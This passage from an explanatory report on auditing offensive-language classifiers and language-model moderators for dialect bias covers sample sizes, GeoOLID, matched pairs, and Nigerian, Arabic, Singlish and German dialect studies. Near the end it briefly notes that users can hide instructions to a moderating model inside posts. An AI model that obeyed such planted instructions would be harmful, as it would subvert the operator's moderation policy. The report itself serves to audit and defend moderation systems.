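where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if there were no gap, the test would report one only 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance that the test detects a gap of this size. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.214 ÷ 0.00384, or about 440 texts.

Offensive texts do not count towards the 440, so if a third of the collected texts turn out to be offensive, the auditor has to label about 660 per dialect. To detect a gap half as large (12.3% against 9.2%), the auditor would need about 1,560 inoffensive texts per dialect.

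Even 440 texts give only a rough estimate of the gap's size. If the test found error rates of 15.4% and 9.2%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 1.9 to 10.5 percentage points. An auditor could then say that a gap exists, but not whether it is large or small, and should report the interval along with the difference.

The formula also assumes the texts are independent, which is not true if a few accounts wrote most of them. With five messages per account and a correlation of 0.2 between the errors on one account's messages, the auditor would need 1.8 times as many texts, or about 790. Sampling one message per account avoids this problem.

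Measuring the false negative rate requires a separate sample of offensive texts. If about 3% of random tweets are offensive, as Rosenthal and colleagues' estimate suggests, finding 440 of them would take almost 15,000 random tweets per dialect. Auditors will usually have to search for offensive tweets instead of sampling at random.

### A worked case from fifteen cities

Lwowski, Rad and Rios (2022), in *Measuring Geographic Performance Disparities of Offensive Language Classifiers*, came close to running this test in full. They started with five million archived tweets about Covid-19, sent from 15 US cities between February and May 2020. They picked some at random and others by searching for offensive words, the search phrases used to build OLID (Zampieri and colleagues' training set), and words such as "china" and "wuhan". The resulting dataset, GeoOLID, has 14,090 tweets, between 906 and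 1,002 per city.

Three graduate students from a group of twenty labelled each tweet using OLID's rule. Their agreement was moderate (kappa of 0.47). The three researchers then independently relabelled the tweets on which the students had disagreed, which raised agreement to 0.83. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. They labelled 4,831 tweets offensive.

They trained five types of model on OLID: a linear model that assigns weights to words, three older kinds of neural network, and BERT. They scored each model in each city with F1, which combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of offensive texts it catches. F1 is low if either share is low, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives the five models' average F1 for seven of the cities.

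| City | Black residents | Tweets labelled offensive | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit | 78% | 40% | 0.715 | 15.5% |
| Memphis | 62% | 39% | 0.704 | 16.2% |
| Baltimore | 58% | 31% | 0.663 | 12.8% |
| Houston | 23% | 32% | 0.588 | 14.5% |
| New York | 22% | 27% | 0.621 | 10.6% |
| Miami | 13% | 23% | 0.660 | 9.3% |
| Phoenix | 8% | 38% | 0.626 | 16.7% |

F1 alone can hide a high false positive rate. Detroit had the highest F1 of the fifteen cities but also the fourth-highest false positive rate. Houston had the lowest F1, but part of the difference between the two cities comes from the mix of tweets, because F1 rises with the share of offensive texts even for a model that guesses. Random guessing scored 0.458 in Detroit and 0.381 in Houston.

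Model choice raises the same issue. Of the five models, BERT had the lowest average F1 (0.634) but also the lowest false positive rate (8.6%, against 20.1% for the linear model), so a team choosing by F1 would have rejected it.

Lwowski and colleagues then sorted the tweets with the dialect estimator and found the false positive rates used in the calculation above, 15.4% for AAE and 9.2% for Standard American English. They give counts of 3,392 and 5,789 tweets, which are probably counts of inoffensive tweets because they add up to almost exactly the number of those in GeoOLID. If so, the 6.2-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 4.8 to 7.6 points and is very unlikely to be due to chance. Lwowski and colleagues do not say which of the five models produced these rates, or what score a tweet needed to count as AAE.

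Under OLID's labelling rule, a friendly AAE tweet containing a swear word counts as offensive, so flagging it counts as correct. GeoOLID therefore leaves out one of the most common complaints about these classifiers, that they flag friendly swearing and reclaimed slurs. The rule also means that the 6.2-point gap comes from tweets in which the labellers saw no profanity, so more frequent swearing in AAE cannot explain the gap unless the labellers overlooked some of the swearing.

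All the tweets come from archives about Covid-19 in the first months of the pandemic, which limits how far the rates apply. The labellers were told to count any mention of the "Wuhan virus" or "China flu" as a targeted offence, a rule that a model trained on OLID could not have learned. The word lists also brought in harmless tweets that look like abuse. On a platform's ordinary messages, both false positive rates would probably be lower, and the gap could be larger or smaller.

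### Why a city's population did not predict its errors

Lwowski and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between a city's false positive rate and its share of Black residents. This surprised them, since tweets from cities with more Black residents did score higher for AAE (a correlation of 0.57). If classifiers over-flag AAE, one might expect more false positives in those cities.

They give two reasons. First, AAE is not widely used in the tweets, since even people who speak it do not always write in it, so errors on AAE are a poor guide to errors on most of what a city's Black residents post. Second, the topics people discussed and the positions they took affected errors more than dialect did. The models could not interpret phrases such as "Wuhan virus".

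Their own figures support both reasons. The average AAE score ran from 0.126 in New York to 0.209 in Memphis. If those were the shares of tweets in AAE, a gap of 6.2 points between the dialects would add only half a point to the difference between the two cities, while the cities' actual rates span 7.4 points. For the second reason, the published counts give a correlation of about 0.8 between the share of a city's tweets that the labellers called offensive and its false positive rate. Cities with more heated arguments probably also produced more harmless tweets that look heated.

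The null result is also weak evidence. With 15 cities, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to be statistically significant, and the observed 0.10 is compatible with a true value between −0.43 and 0.58. Smaller areas differ more in their populations, so they give a sharper test. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* used 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles County and found that a BERT-based emotion classifier predicted anger more often in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). That result is about predictions, not errors, so it does not contradict GeoOLID. Neither result justifies using a city's population instead of testing the classifier on the texts themselves.

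### The objection about base rates

Much of the evidence for a dialect gap comes from unlabelled tweets. For their 2019 paper on racial bias, Davidson and colleagues used five simple word-based classifiers, each trained on a different dataset. They ran these on 1.1 million tweets by people whose language the dialect estimator placed, on average, at the AAE end, and on 14.5 million by people at the white end.

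| Training data | Label | AAE-aligned tweets with the label | White-aligned tweets with the label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Davidson 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Golbeck 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
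| Founta 2018 | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |

The only label that went to white-aligned tweets more often was "racism", in the classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data, which gave that label to fewer than one tweet in 300. Davidson and colleagues report very small p-values, but these mean little, and the ratios are more useful. To get the p-values, they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and treated the 1,000 results as separate observations, so drawing more samples would have made the p-values smaller still.

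These flag rates also depend on how many tweets in each dialect are offensive. A classifier might wrongly flag 5% of inoffensive tweets and catch 80% of offensive ones in both dialects. If 3% of standard tweets and 10% of AAE tweets are offensive, it flags 7.25% of standard tweets and 12.5% of AAE tweets. The ratio is 1.7, although the classifier's error rates are the same for both dialects. Davidson and colleagues say they cannot rule this out without reliable labels for both abuse and race.

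*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* counts every AAE tweet as harmless, on the grounds that hate speech is rare on social media. This is reasonable for hate speech, but much less so for a label such as "offensive" or "abusive" that covers ordinary swearing. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* linked one topic in the Founta tweets to both AAE and abuse, and that topic consisted mainly of curse words. On average, it made up more than half the content of a tweet with an 80% chance of being AAE. This exaggerates the amount of swearing in AAE generally, because the Founta collectors had searched for offensive words. The paper's two researchers also read the tweets most typical of the topic and thought it unclear whether any of them, apart from one racist imitation of AAE, was meant to be abusive.

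If the classifier trained on the Davidson collection had the same error rates in both dialects, AAE tweets would have to be offensive at least 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones to produce the table's figures for "offensive". Rates of swearing might differ that much, so we can't tell from the table alone whether the classifier makes more mistakes on AAE.

The objection also confuses the classifier's errors with the effects of the operator's policy. If the policy counts friendly swearing as offensive, a classifier that flags it is following the policy, and the policy falls more heavily on people who swear among friends. An auditor can separate the two by collecting two labels for each text, one for whether it is offensive under the policy and one for whether a speaker of the dialect would take it as hostile. Comparing the classifier's output with the first label measures the classifier's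 own errors, and comparing it with the second also counts errors that come from the policy.

Human labels remove the base-rate problem because they make it possible to calculate a false positive rate, which counts only inoffensive texts. GeoOLID's gap is therefore better evidence, although it is smaller than most of the ratios in the table. It still depends on how accurately the students labelled the tweets. If they marked harmless AAE tweets as offensive, some wrong flags were counted as correct and the true gap is larger. If they missed insults in AAE tweets, the true gap is smaller.

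### Matching on keywords

Davidson and colleagues tried to answer the objection by comparing only tweets that contain the same word. They ran the comparison for a reclaimed form of the n-word, which occurred in 2.25% of AAE-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and for a common sexist insult, which occurred in 1.7% and 0.5%.

When the comparison was limited to tweets sharing a keyword, the gaps mostly shrank, and some reversed. For tweets with the n-word form, the classifier trained on the Davidson collection chose "hate speech" less often for AAE-aligned tweets (58% against 65%) and "offensive" more often (42% against 35%). It gave one of these two labels to over 99% of the tweets in both groups, so context almost never changed whether a tweet was flagged. Matching on a keyword hides the harm in this case, because a rule that flags every use of a word wrongly flags far more tweets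 from people who often use it harmlessly.

The classifier gave one of its two negative labels to 22.2% of AAE-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 13.8 points. The same figures imply that the two words could account for at most about 3.5 of those points, even if the classifier flagged every tweet containing either one. The rest must come from other swear words, the spelling and vocabulary of AAE, or real differences in content.

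The clearest sign of a dialect effect is a difference in labels unrelated to the keyword. Among tweets with the n-word form, the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data labelled 14.7% of AAE-aligned tweets as sexist, compared with 10.0% of white-aligned ones. Even this difference is not conclusive, because the AAE-aligned tweets may also have contained the sexist insult more often.

### Separating swear words from grammar

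In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) changed the words in tweets instead of matching tweets by the words they contain. They trained one BERT classifier on the Davidson collection and another on part of the Founta collection, and ran both on 50,000 tweets that scored at least 0.9 for African American English. They then replaced each swear word in about 6,000 tweets with a milder word of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass" or "man" for a form of the n-word.

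| Label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson data) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech (Davidson data) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (Founta data) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hate speech (Founta data) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swear words matter a great deal, especially to the classifier that had called many of these tweets hate speech. But both classifiers still flagged more than half of the reworded tweets, partly because the rewording was imperfect. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. The replacement words could also trigger a classifier. For example, the one trained on the Davidson collection labelled "Brittany dry butt" offensive.

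Harris and colleagues tested the effect of grammar by making word lists for four features of AAE, such as "I be" for habitual "be" and "finna" for something about to happen, and comparing the flag rates of tweets that matched each list. The classifier trained on the Davidson collection labelled between 25% and 29% of the tweets matching each list offensive, against 28% of all 50,000 tweets. The other classifier showed a similar pattern. They concluded that these four features have little effect.

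All 50,000 tweets were in AAE, so the comparison shows only that an AAE tweet with habitual "be" fares about as well as other AAE tweets. It doesn't show whether the tweet fares worse than the same message in standard English, a comparison Harris and colleagues leave to future work. Their lists also include words that many other Americans use, such as "wanna" and "gonna", and detect a dropped "is" only in a few fixed phrases.

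### Matched pairs

The most direct way to compare error rates between dialects is to score matched pairs, such as "She at the library studying" and "She is at the library studying". Every message occurs once in each dialect, so the base rate of offensive messages is the same in both.

Only pairs that receive different verdicts provide evidence of a gap. Suppose an auditor runs 200 harmless pairs, and the classifier flags only the AAE version in 24 of them and only the standard version in 8. The gap is 16 out of 200, or 8 percentage points. McNemar's test divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum, which gives 16² ÷ 32 = 8. This exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. If the verdicts differ on a tenth of pairs, about 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the 6.2-point gap. Without pairing, the same test would need 440 texts per dialect.

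Good pairs of utterances are hard to find in ordinary language. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) searched recorded speech for pairs that were close in meaning but scored at opposite ends of a classifier's range. Of 592,606 pairs with such different scores, 243 were close in meaning, and a similar search on Twitter found none. So researchers write the second utterance in each pair themselves or pay someone to do it.

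For *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (2020), crowd workers rewrote 2,019 AAE tweets in standard English. Native speakers of AAE judged 90% of a sample of 156 pairs to have the same intent. An auditor who uses the collection should expect about one pair in ten to differ in intent, and should ask AAE speakers to remove those pairs first. The auditor should also check whether the crowd workers dropped swear words, since that would bring back the problem of word choice.

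*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* added AAE grammar to 20 messages in standard English. For each message, it calculated the difference in the share of "toxic" answers between the two versions, then tested whether the average difference was zero. Of the 19 language models, 18 called the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. The sample is small, and the gap is not a difference in false positive rates because all the messages expressed confrontation or frustration. However, base rates cannot explain the result, since each message was compared with its own AAE version.

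How a test presents texts can change the result. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models linked AAE tweets with more negative traits than standard ones, and more strongly when shown both versions together. The test of 19 models gave each model ten messages at a time, randomly mixing the two dialects, which may have widened the gap. Moderation systems usually score one message at a time, so an audit should too.

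Holding the wording constant can also hide a real problem. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested how error rates vary with the group a text mentions, not with its dialect. One language model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the researchers compared the same sentences with only the group changed, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of GLM's 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which have no equivalent for many other groups. The matched comparison shows that the test set had exaggerated the model's reaction to the mention of Black people. But users do write reclaimed slurs, and flagging harmless uses of them would still be wrong. An auditor needs matched pairs to find the cause of a gap and a sample of real messages to find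 out how many people it affects.

### What newer classifiers show

The gap persists in transformer classifiers, though most recent tests still lack human labels. *Data Caricatures* also tested 16 automated filters, including toxicity and quality filters, that developers use to clean web text before training language models on it. Thirteen were more likely to remove AAE texts than texts in mainstream white English. These results are limited because nobody labelled the texts for offence and native speakers had confirmed few of the estimator's choices.

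In 2025, Ghimire tested a BERT-based toxicity model whose makers now recommend a successor that Ghimire did not test. An audit applies only to the version tested, so the operator has to repeat it after an update.

In *System Demo*, Grace, Seabrum and colleagues (2022) present OLEA, a free tool that breaks down a classifier's errors by features of the text, including its estimated dialect. They tried it on a transformer trained on OLID's labels. In a difficult test set of 2,016 texts, the model wrongly flagged half of the 1,072 that were labeled inoffensive, and it did poorly on reclaimed slurs. It was right on 70% of the texts where all the annotators agreed, but only 50% of those where they did not. It would be sensible to report the dialect gap separately for these two kinds of text, since an "error" on a text the annotators disagreed on may be a matter of opinion.

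The largest recent gap measured against human labels is in detecting emotion, not offence. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, the Los Angeles study, reports that the BERT-based classifier SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few AAE features and 60% of those with many. For GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's language model, the false positive rate for anger was 2.8 times as high on the tweets with many AAE features. Readers fluent in AAE labelled the tweets with many AAE features, so labellers' unfamiliarity with the dialect does not explain the errors. But there were only three of these readers, with one or two labelling each tweet, and a larger, mostly different group labelled the rest. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a difference between the two groups of labellers. An auditor can avoid this by having the same people, all familiar with both varieties, label both sets.

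## Testing other dialects and the abuse that classifiers miss

African American English (AAE) is easier to audit than most dialects because researchers have built a dialect estimator, several collections of labelled tweets and a set of matched pairs for it. Few other varieties have any of these. Only five of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed used a location filter to find texts. Many dialects also have no fixed spelling, and in some places people mix several languages in one sentence. An auditor can still compare error rates between varieties, but needs another way to sort the texts by dialect. Missed abuse also matters more for these dialects, because most of the insults that people use in Lagos or Singapore are missing from the training data of a classifier trained on American English.

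### Sorting texts without a dialect estimator

The simplest alternative to an estimator is asking people who speak the dialect. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic to study sexism. They picked videos whose main speakers used the right dialect, but people from other countries also comment on those videos, so they had three native speakers check each comment. They dropped 739 comments, about a tenth, because fewer than two of the three recognised the dialect as their own, which left 6,731.

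To count as native speakers, annotators had to be citizens of the country who were born and living there. In an earlier pilot that screened only for residence, some annotators' labels had differed sharply from everyone else's.

Other teams select tweets by the user's location. For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) downloaded the tweets of 2.8 million accounts with a profile location in Nigeria. About 77% of the tweets were in English and 7% in Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole. The test results combine all the languages, so they show how classifiers perform on Nigerian users' tweets in general, but an auditor interested in Pidgin would have to test those tweets separately.

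### Nigerian tweets and American training data

A word can be harmless in one country and an insult in another. Tonneau and colleagues found that a model trained on American posts gave very high hate scores to a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you" because one of its words is spelled like an English antisemitic slur. In *Geographic Dialect Bias in Multiclass Classification Models*, Wong applied a model trained on American tweets to tweets from New Zealand and found that it often mistook "bugger" for offensive language. Wong gives no error rates, but Tonneau and colleagues' Nigerian study includes figures.

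Four Nigerian annotators, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, labelled two test sets for hate speech, with three people judging each tweet. One set was a random sample of 30,000 tweets, of which only 49 were hateful. The other contained the 200 or so tweets that each of ten locally trained models had scored highest, and half of these were hateful.

The measure was average precision. To calculate it, one ranks the tweets by the classifier's score, finds the share of tweets up to each hateful tweet that are hateful, counting that tweet, and averages those shares. A random ranking would score about the same as the share of hateful tweets in the set, which gives the first row of the table.

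| Classifier | Labels it learned from | High-scoring tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | None | 50% | 0.16% |
| XLM-T | American posts | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | Not public | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| XLM-T | Nigerian tweets | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| NaijaXLM-T | Nigerian tweets | 89.3% | 33.7% |

XLM-T is a multilingual transformer trained on tweets. After learning from American labels, it scored 84.2% on unseen American posts but barely better than chance on the high-scoring Nigerian tweets. The same model with Nigerian labels reached 84.5% on those tweets, so the labelled examples made the difference. This comparison slightly favours the local models because they were used to select the tweets. The gap is just as clear in the random sample, which they were not used to select, though that result is based on 49 hateful tweets.

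The score in the last row falls from 89.3% to 33.7% because hate speech is so rare in ordinary tweets. The drop is not due to dialect, since the model and the country are the same in both columns. Only a comparison down a column shows the effect of the training data.

The rarity of hateful tweets also makes flags less reliable. With a locally trained classifier, moderators who read the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would catch about 60% of the hateful ones. Nigerian Twitter had about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, so moderators would read 9,200 a day, of which roughly 900 would be hateful. Nine flags in ten would be wrong, even though the false positive rate would be under 1%. If a platform stored the flags before anyone had read the tweets, most of those records would be wrong.

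### Finding the abuse that nobody flagged

Auditors who search for offensive words to measure a false negative rate can miss most of the abuse. Tonneau and colleagues compiled 89 hate-related keywords and 45 names of frequently targeted groups, but about 94% of the hateful tweets in the random Nigerian sample contained none of them. An auditor who relied on that list would test the classifier on a small and untypical part of the abuse, probably the part that is easiest for it to detect.

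Random sampling avoids the problem but requires much more labelling. When 0.16% of tweets are hateful, collecting the 440 hateful tweets per dialect that a comparison can require would mean labelling about 270,000 tweets in each dialect. Pooling the highest-scoring tweets from several classifiers requires far less labelling, but it can't find abuse that all of them miss, so the measured miss rate is likely to be too low. Bazaid and Zubiaga's data have a milder form of the same weakness. They used a small language model to pick out comments that were probably sexist. These made up 42% of their sample, compared with 17% of all the comments they had collected. Sexist comments that the model missed are therefore under-represented, although the other 58% of the sample should contain some.

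### Arabic dialects

*Content-Localization based System for Analyzing Sentiment and Hate Behaviors* (2023) tested a hate speech classifier made for Gulf Arabic on tweets in Levantine Arabic, the variety of Lebanon and its neighbours. The classifier caught 38% of the hateful tweets, and 81% of its flags were right. For every 100 hateful tweets, it missed 62 and wrongly flagged about nine harmless ones. Counting only the wrong flags would have hidden the missed tweets. The paper explains that the same expression can mean different things in different dialects.

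The project then used its Gulf and Levantine classifiers to compare hate speech in Saudi Arabia and Lebanon during the Covid-19 pandemic. It detected hate in 7% of the Saudi material and 18% of the Lebanese material. Some of that difference may come from the classifiers, since they can miss different shares of the abuse.

Spelling variation also makes abuse harder to detect. Arabic dialects have no official spelling, and *Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter* (2020) notes that many tweets spell words creatively, which led some researchers to use models that process single characters. A model that recognizes only whole words gets no information from an insult with an unfamiliar spelling.

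Bazaid and Zubiaga compared newer models at detecting sexist comments. They trained two Arabic transformers, AraBERT and MARBERT, on about 1,500 labelled comments per dialect. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and four language models built for Arabic, giving each a definition of sexism and eight examples. The table shows macro-F1 scores for five of these models. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for sexist and non-sexist comments.

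| Model | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT, trained on the comments | 0.758 | 0.732 | 0.776 |
| MARBERT, trained on the comments | 0.750 | 0.745 | 0.743 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.782 | 0.737 | 0.837 |
| ALLaM | 0.688 | 0.605 | 0.712 |
| Fanar | 0.670 | 0.506 | 0.675 |

GPT-5.6 Terra and the two trained models, AraBERT and MARBERT, have fairly similar scores, but GPT-5.6 Terra flags more harmless comments and misses fewer sexist ones. Across the three dialects, it flagged 18–23% of the comments that all three annotators had judged harmless and missed 7% of those that all three had called sexist. AraBERT and MARBERT flagged 12–14% of the harmless comments and missed 20–22% of the sexist ones. Many of the comments GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged were religious advice, such as an Egyptian comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. AraBERT and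 MARBERT both missed an Egyptian comment claiming that spinsters and divorced women take most psychiatric medication. A platform's choice of model could therefore affect how often Egyptian users have harmless comments flagged and how often they are exposed to sexist ones.

The language models did worst on Egyptian comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that the Egyptian test set had fewer sexist comments and fewer that divided the annotators, but this accounted for at most 0.027 of gaps that ranged from 0.07 to 0.17. They also scored each comment with ALDi, a tool that rates Arabic text from 0 (the standard variety) to 1 (fully dialectal). Egyptian comments had the highest average, at 0.75, followed by Moroccan at 0.60 and Saudi at 0.49. But within each dialect, only ALLaM and Fanar made clearly more errors on the most dialectal quarter of the comments than on the least dialectal quarter.

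A third possible explanation is that the annotators applied different standards. Different people labelled each dialect, and the Egyptian annotators called the fewest comments sexist. If they had a higher threshold for sexism, a model that was consistent across dialects would appear to over-flag Egyptian Arabic. Having the same people label every dialect would settle this, but annotators fluent in all three may be hard to find. It would be more practical to have every group also label a shared set of comments, which Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to do with a subset of theirs. Their labels cover only sexism, so the figures don't measure error rates on offensive language in general.

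### Singapore and its definitions

Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, mixes English with Malay, Tamil, Hokkien and other Chinese varieties. "Chionging", for example, adds the English "-ing" to a Chinese verb meaning "to rush". *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) quotes a forum comment that warns people it calls "ceca" to keep quiet or be beaten up by "sinkies". "Ceca", a slur for Indian nationals, comes from the initials of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, and "sinkies" is a self-mocking word for Singaporeans. A classifier that has not been trained on either word has little usable information for detecting the threat.

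Foo and Khoo, who work for a Singapore government technology agency, trained their own classifier, also called LionGuard, on 138,000 comments from a local forum and from Reddit. On Singlish text, it beat widely used moderation tools, including OpenAI's and Perspective, by 14% at telling safe comments from unsafe ones and by up to 51% at assigning categories of harm.

These margins depend on how the comments were labelled. Three language models (GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and PaLM 2) labelled both the training and test comments, so OpenAI's tool and Perspective lost points whenever they disagreed with those models, even if a Singaporean would have agreed with their classification. Foo and Khoo did check the labelling against 200 difficult comments that their own team had labelled. They also dropped a fourth model, Llama 2, which missed no unsafe comments only because it called nearly everything unsafe.

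Test results depend on local definitions as well as local words. *Lost in Localization* (2025), which describes another Singapore test set, gives its labellers a Singlish glossary and a list of protected traits. The list leaves out sexuality, so a slur against gay people counts as an insult rather than hate, whereas Foo and Khoo's definition of hate includes sexual orientation. A classifier could therefore give a comment the same label in both tests and be marked wrong in one and right in the other. An auditor should take the definition from the operator's own policy before comparing results.

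### The community-language method

Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Suum Cuique*, replaced the dialect estimator with a model for each community. They collected comments from Reddit forums for five groups: African American, South Asian, Hispanic, Native American and Hawaiian. For each group, they trained BERT to distinguish that group's comments from those of the other four. A text's alignment score is the model's confidence that the text comes from the group, and they called texts scoring at least 0.85 "highly aligned".

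They reasoned that communities discourage language that breaks their norms, so text that closely resembles a community's everyday talk is unlikely to offend its members. If so, few texts labelled offensive should be highly aligned with any community. The table gives the share of offensive-labelled texts that were highly aligned in each of four collections.

| Collection and label | South Asian model | African American model | Average of all five |
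|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, hate | 25.4% | 12.2% | 13.2% |
| OLID, offensive | 16.3% | 15.2% | 9.9% |
| SOLID, offensive | 5.8% | 30.4% | 9.2% |
| Davidson 2017, offensive | 2.2% | 29.9% | 8.9% |

OLID's problem with South Asian language had gone unnoticed because earlier studies had looked mainly at AAE. Khalid and colleagues asked two South Asian Reddit users to judge 78 texts that were highly aligned with the South Asian model and that two classifiers had scored as very offensive. Both users rejected the classifiers' rating in 60 cases and both accepted it in three. They also both rejected 19 of 23 "offensive" labels in OLID. Two African American users judged a separate set of 80 texts. Both rejected the classifiers' rating in 27 cases and both accepted it in 31.

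The 60 out of 78 is not a false positive rate, because Khalid and colleagues chose texts with the highest alignment scores and found the judges by word of mouth. They describe the exercise as an illustration. Many of the rejected flags were on texts with a harmless swear word, such as a complaint about biryani, so some of the disagreements are with OLID's rule on profanity rather than with the classifier.

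The alignment scores have a more serious weakness. The South Asian model learned to tell a South Asian forum from forums for four other minorities, and its training included no mainstream English for contrast. A text by a white American may score high because it resembles the South Asian forum more than the other four. The models are also designed to respond to topic as well as style, so hateful posts about India or Islam on Gab, a largely unmoderated social network, might score as South Asian because of their subject. If so, some of the 25.4% would be abuse aimed at South Asians, not harmless talk by them. The groups also overlap, and the South Asian model labeled 20.7% of the African American comments as South Asian.

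This method would also tend to excuse abuse that is common in a community, such as a sexist insult that is routine in a forum but still hurts the women who read it. It is best used to choose which flagged texts members of the community read again. The auditor should keep the alignment scores, like any dialect label, out of users' records.

### Is dialect just noise to a model?

A model might handle dialect poorly only because the spelling is unfamiliar, as it would with typing errors. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated each text into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. The study measures stereotyped associations, not offence detection, so it can't show whether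 a classifier would flag a Bavarian comment.

They showed ten language models a standard text by one writer and the dialect version by another, then asked the models to assign each of ten adjectives to one of the two. For the trait "uneducated", five adjectives meant uneducated and five meant educated. The bias score is

(share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite) − 1

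A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a complete one. A model that gave each writer four fitting adjectives and one that did not fit would score 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated".

To test whether noise in the text explained the bias, the researchers replaced the dialect text with standard German in which each word had a 50% chance of a random distortion, such as a wrong letter or a missing word. The bias was stronger for dialect than for distorted text in every model and for every trait except "friendly". The difference was statistically significant in all models for "careless" and "rural", and in most models for the other traits.

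This is good evidence that the models react to dialect itself, but not conclusive. Bui and colleagues tried only one level of distortion and did not match it to how far the dialect texts depart from standard German. If dialect changes more than half of the words, that larger difference may explain some of the extra bias. They also found that describing a writer as a dialect user usually produced more bias than showing the dialect itself. Human annotators became more lenient when Sap and colleagues told them the dialect, but an operator shouldn't assume that a language model will do the same.

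Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, tested whether training on noisy text helps a model with dialect. They continued training a language model, Llama-2-7B, on web text that was either clean or had random letter changes. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's output, using only standard-variety examples, and tested it on dialect.

| Task | No extra training | Clean text | Noisy text |
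|---|---|---|---|
| German: what a user is asking for | 61.1% | 65.4% | 71.2% |
| Italian: what a user is asking for | 70.4% | 74.1% | 76.5% |
| Arabic: positive or negative sentiment | 54.5% | 59.1% | 59.3% |

Noise helped a lot in German, where the dialect texts in these tests differed from the standard mostly in spelling. In Arabic it added almost no benefit beyond that of clean text, probably because Arabic dialects also differ in vocabulary and grammar. None of the tasks involved offensive language, but the results suggest that a simple method for handling unfamiliar spelling won't teach a classifier that a familiar word is an insult in another dialect.

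An auditor can test for both problems by adding a third version to each matched pair, so that every message appears in the standard variety, in dialect, and in the standard variety with typing errors. If the classifier wrongly flags the dialect and misspelled versions equally often, unfamiliar spelling is the likely cause. If it flags the dialect version more often, the auditor should look at the vocabulary and the training labels. Some messages should contain real insults written by speakers of the dialect, so the auditor can see whether the classifier catches an insult in the standard version but misses it in dialect, without reading hundreds of thousands of random posts.

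## Auditing language models used as moderators

Most of the classifiers tested above learned what counts as offensive from labelled examples. Many operators now give a language model a written policy instead and ask whether a post breaks it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes how this approach lets a platform change its rules by editing a text, without collecting new labels or retraining a model. Auditors also benefit because they can read the policy, but how the model applies it to a post in African American English (AAE) still depends on training that they usually can't inspect.

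*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a language model moderates a post. A program combines the instructions, the policy and the post into one prompt. The model gives a probability that the post violates the policy, and the operator compares it with a threshold, so false positive and false negative rates mean the same as before. The paper's example prompt also includes the account's name, biography and stated country, so the same words could be flagged from one account but not from another.

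*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) warns that a policy in a prompt is not stable enough by itself. For example, users can hide instructions to the model inside a post, and the software around the model also affects its behavior. The paper concludes that operators need thorough evaluations as well as a prompt.

### What reliance on Perspective cost

Jigsaw states in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective, its toxicity scoring service, will run until 31 December 2026 and that it will not help customers migrate. Operators who still use Perspective may soon have to switch to another tool. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied how a decade of dependence on Perspective affected research. They found 241 papers that used or studied it: 83 tested it, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it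 to filter training text for language models, 61 used it to evaluate such models, and 18 critiqued it.

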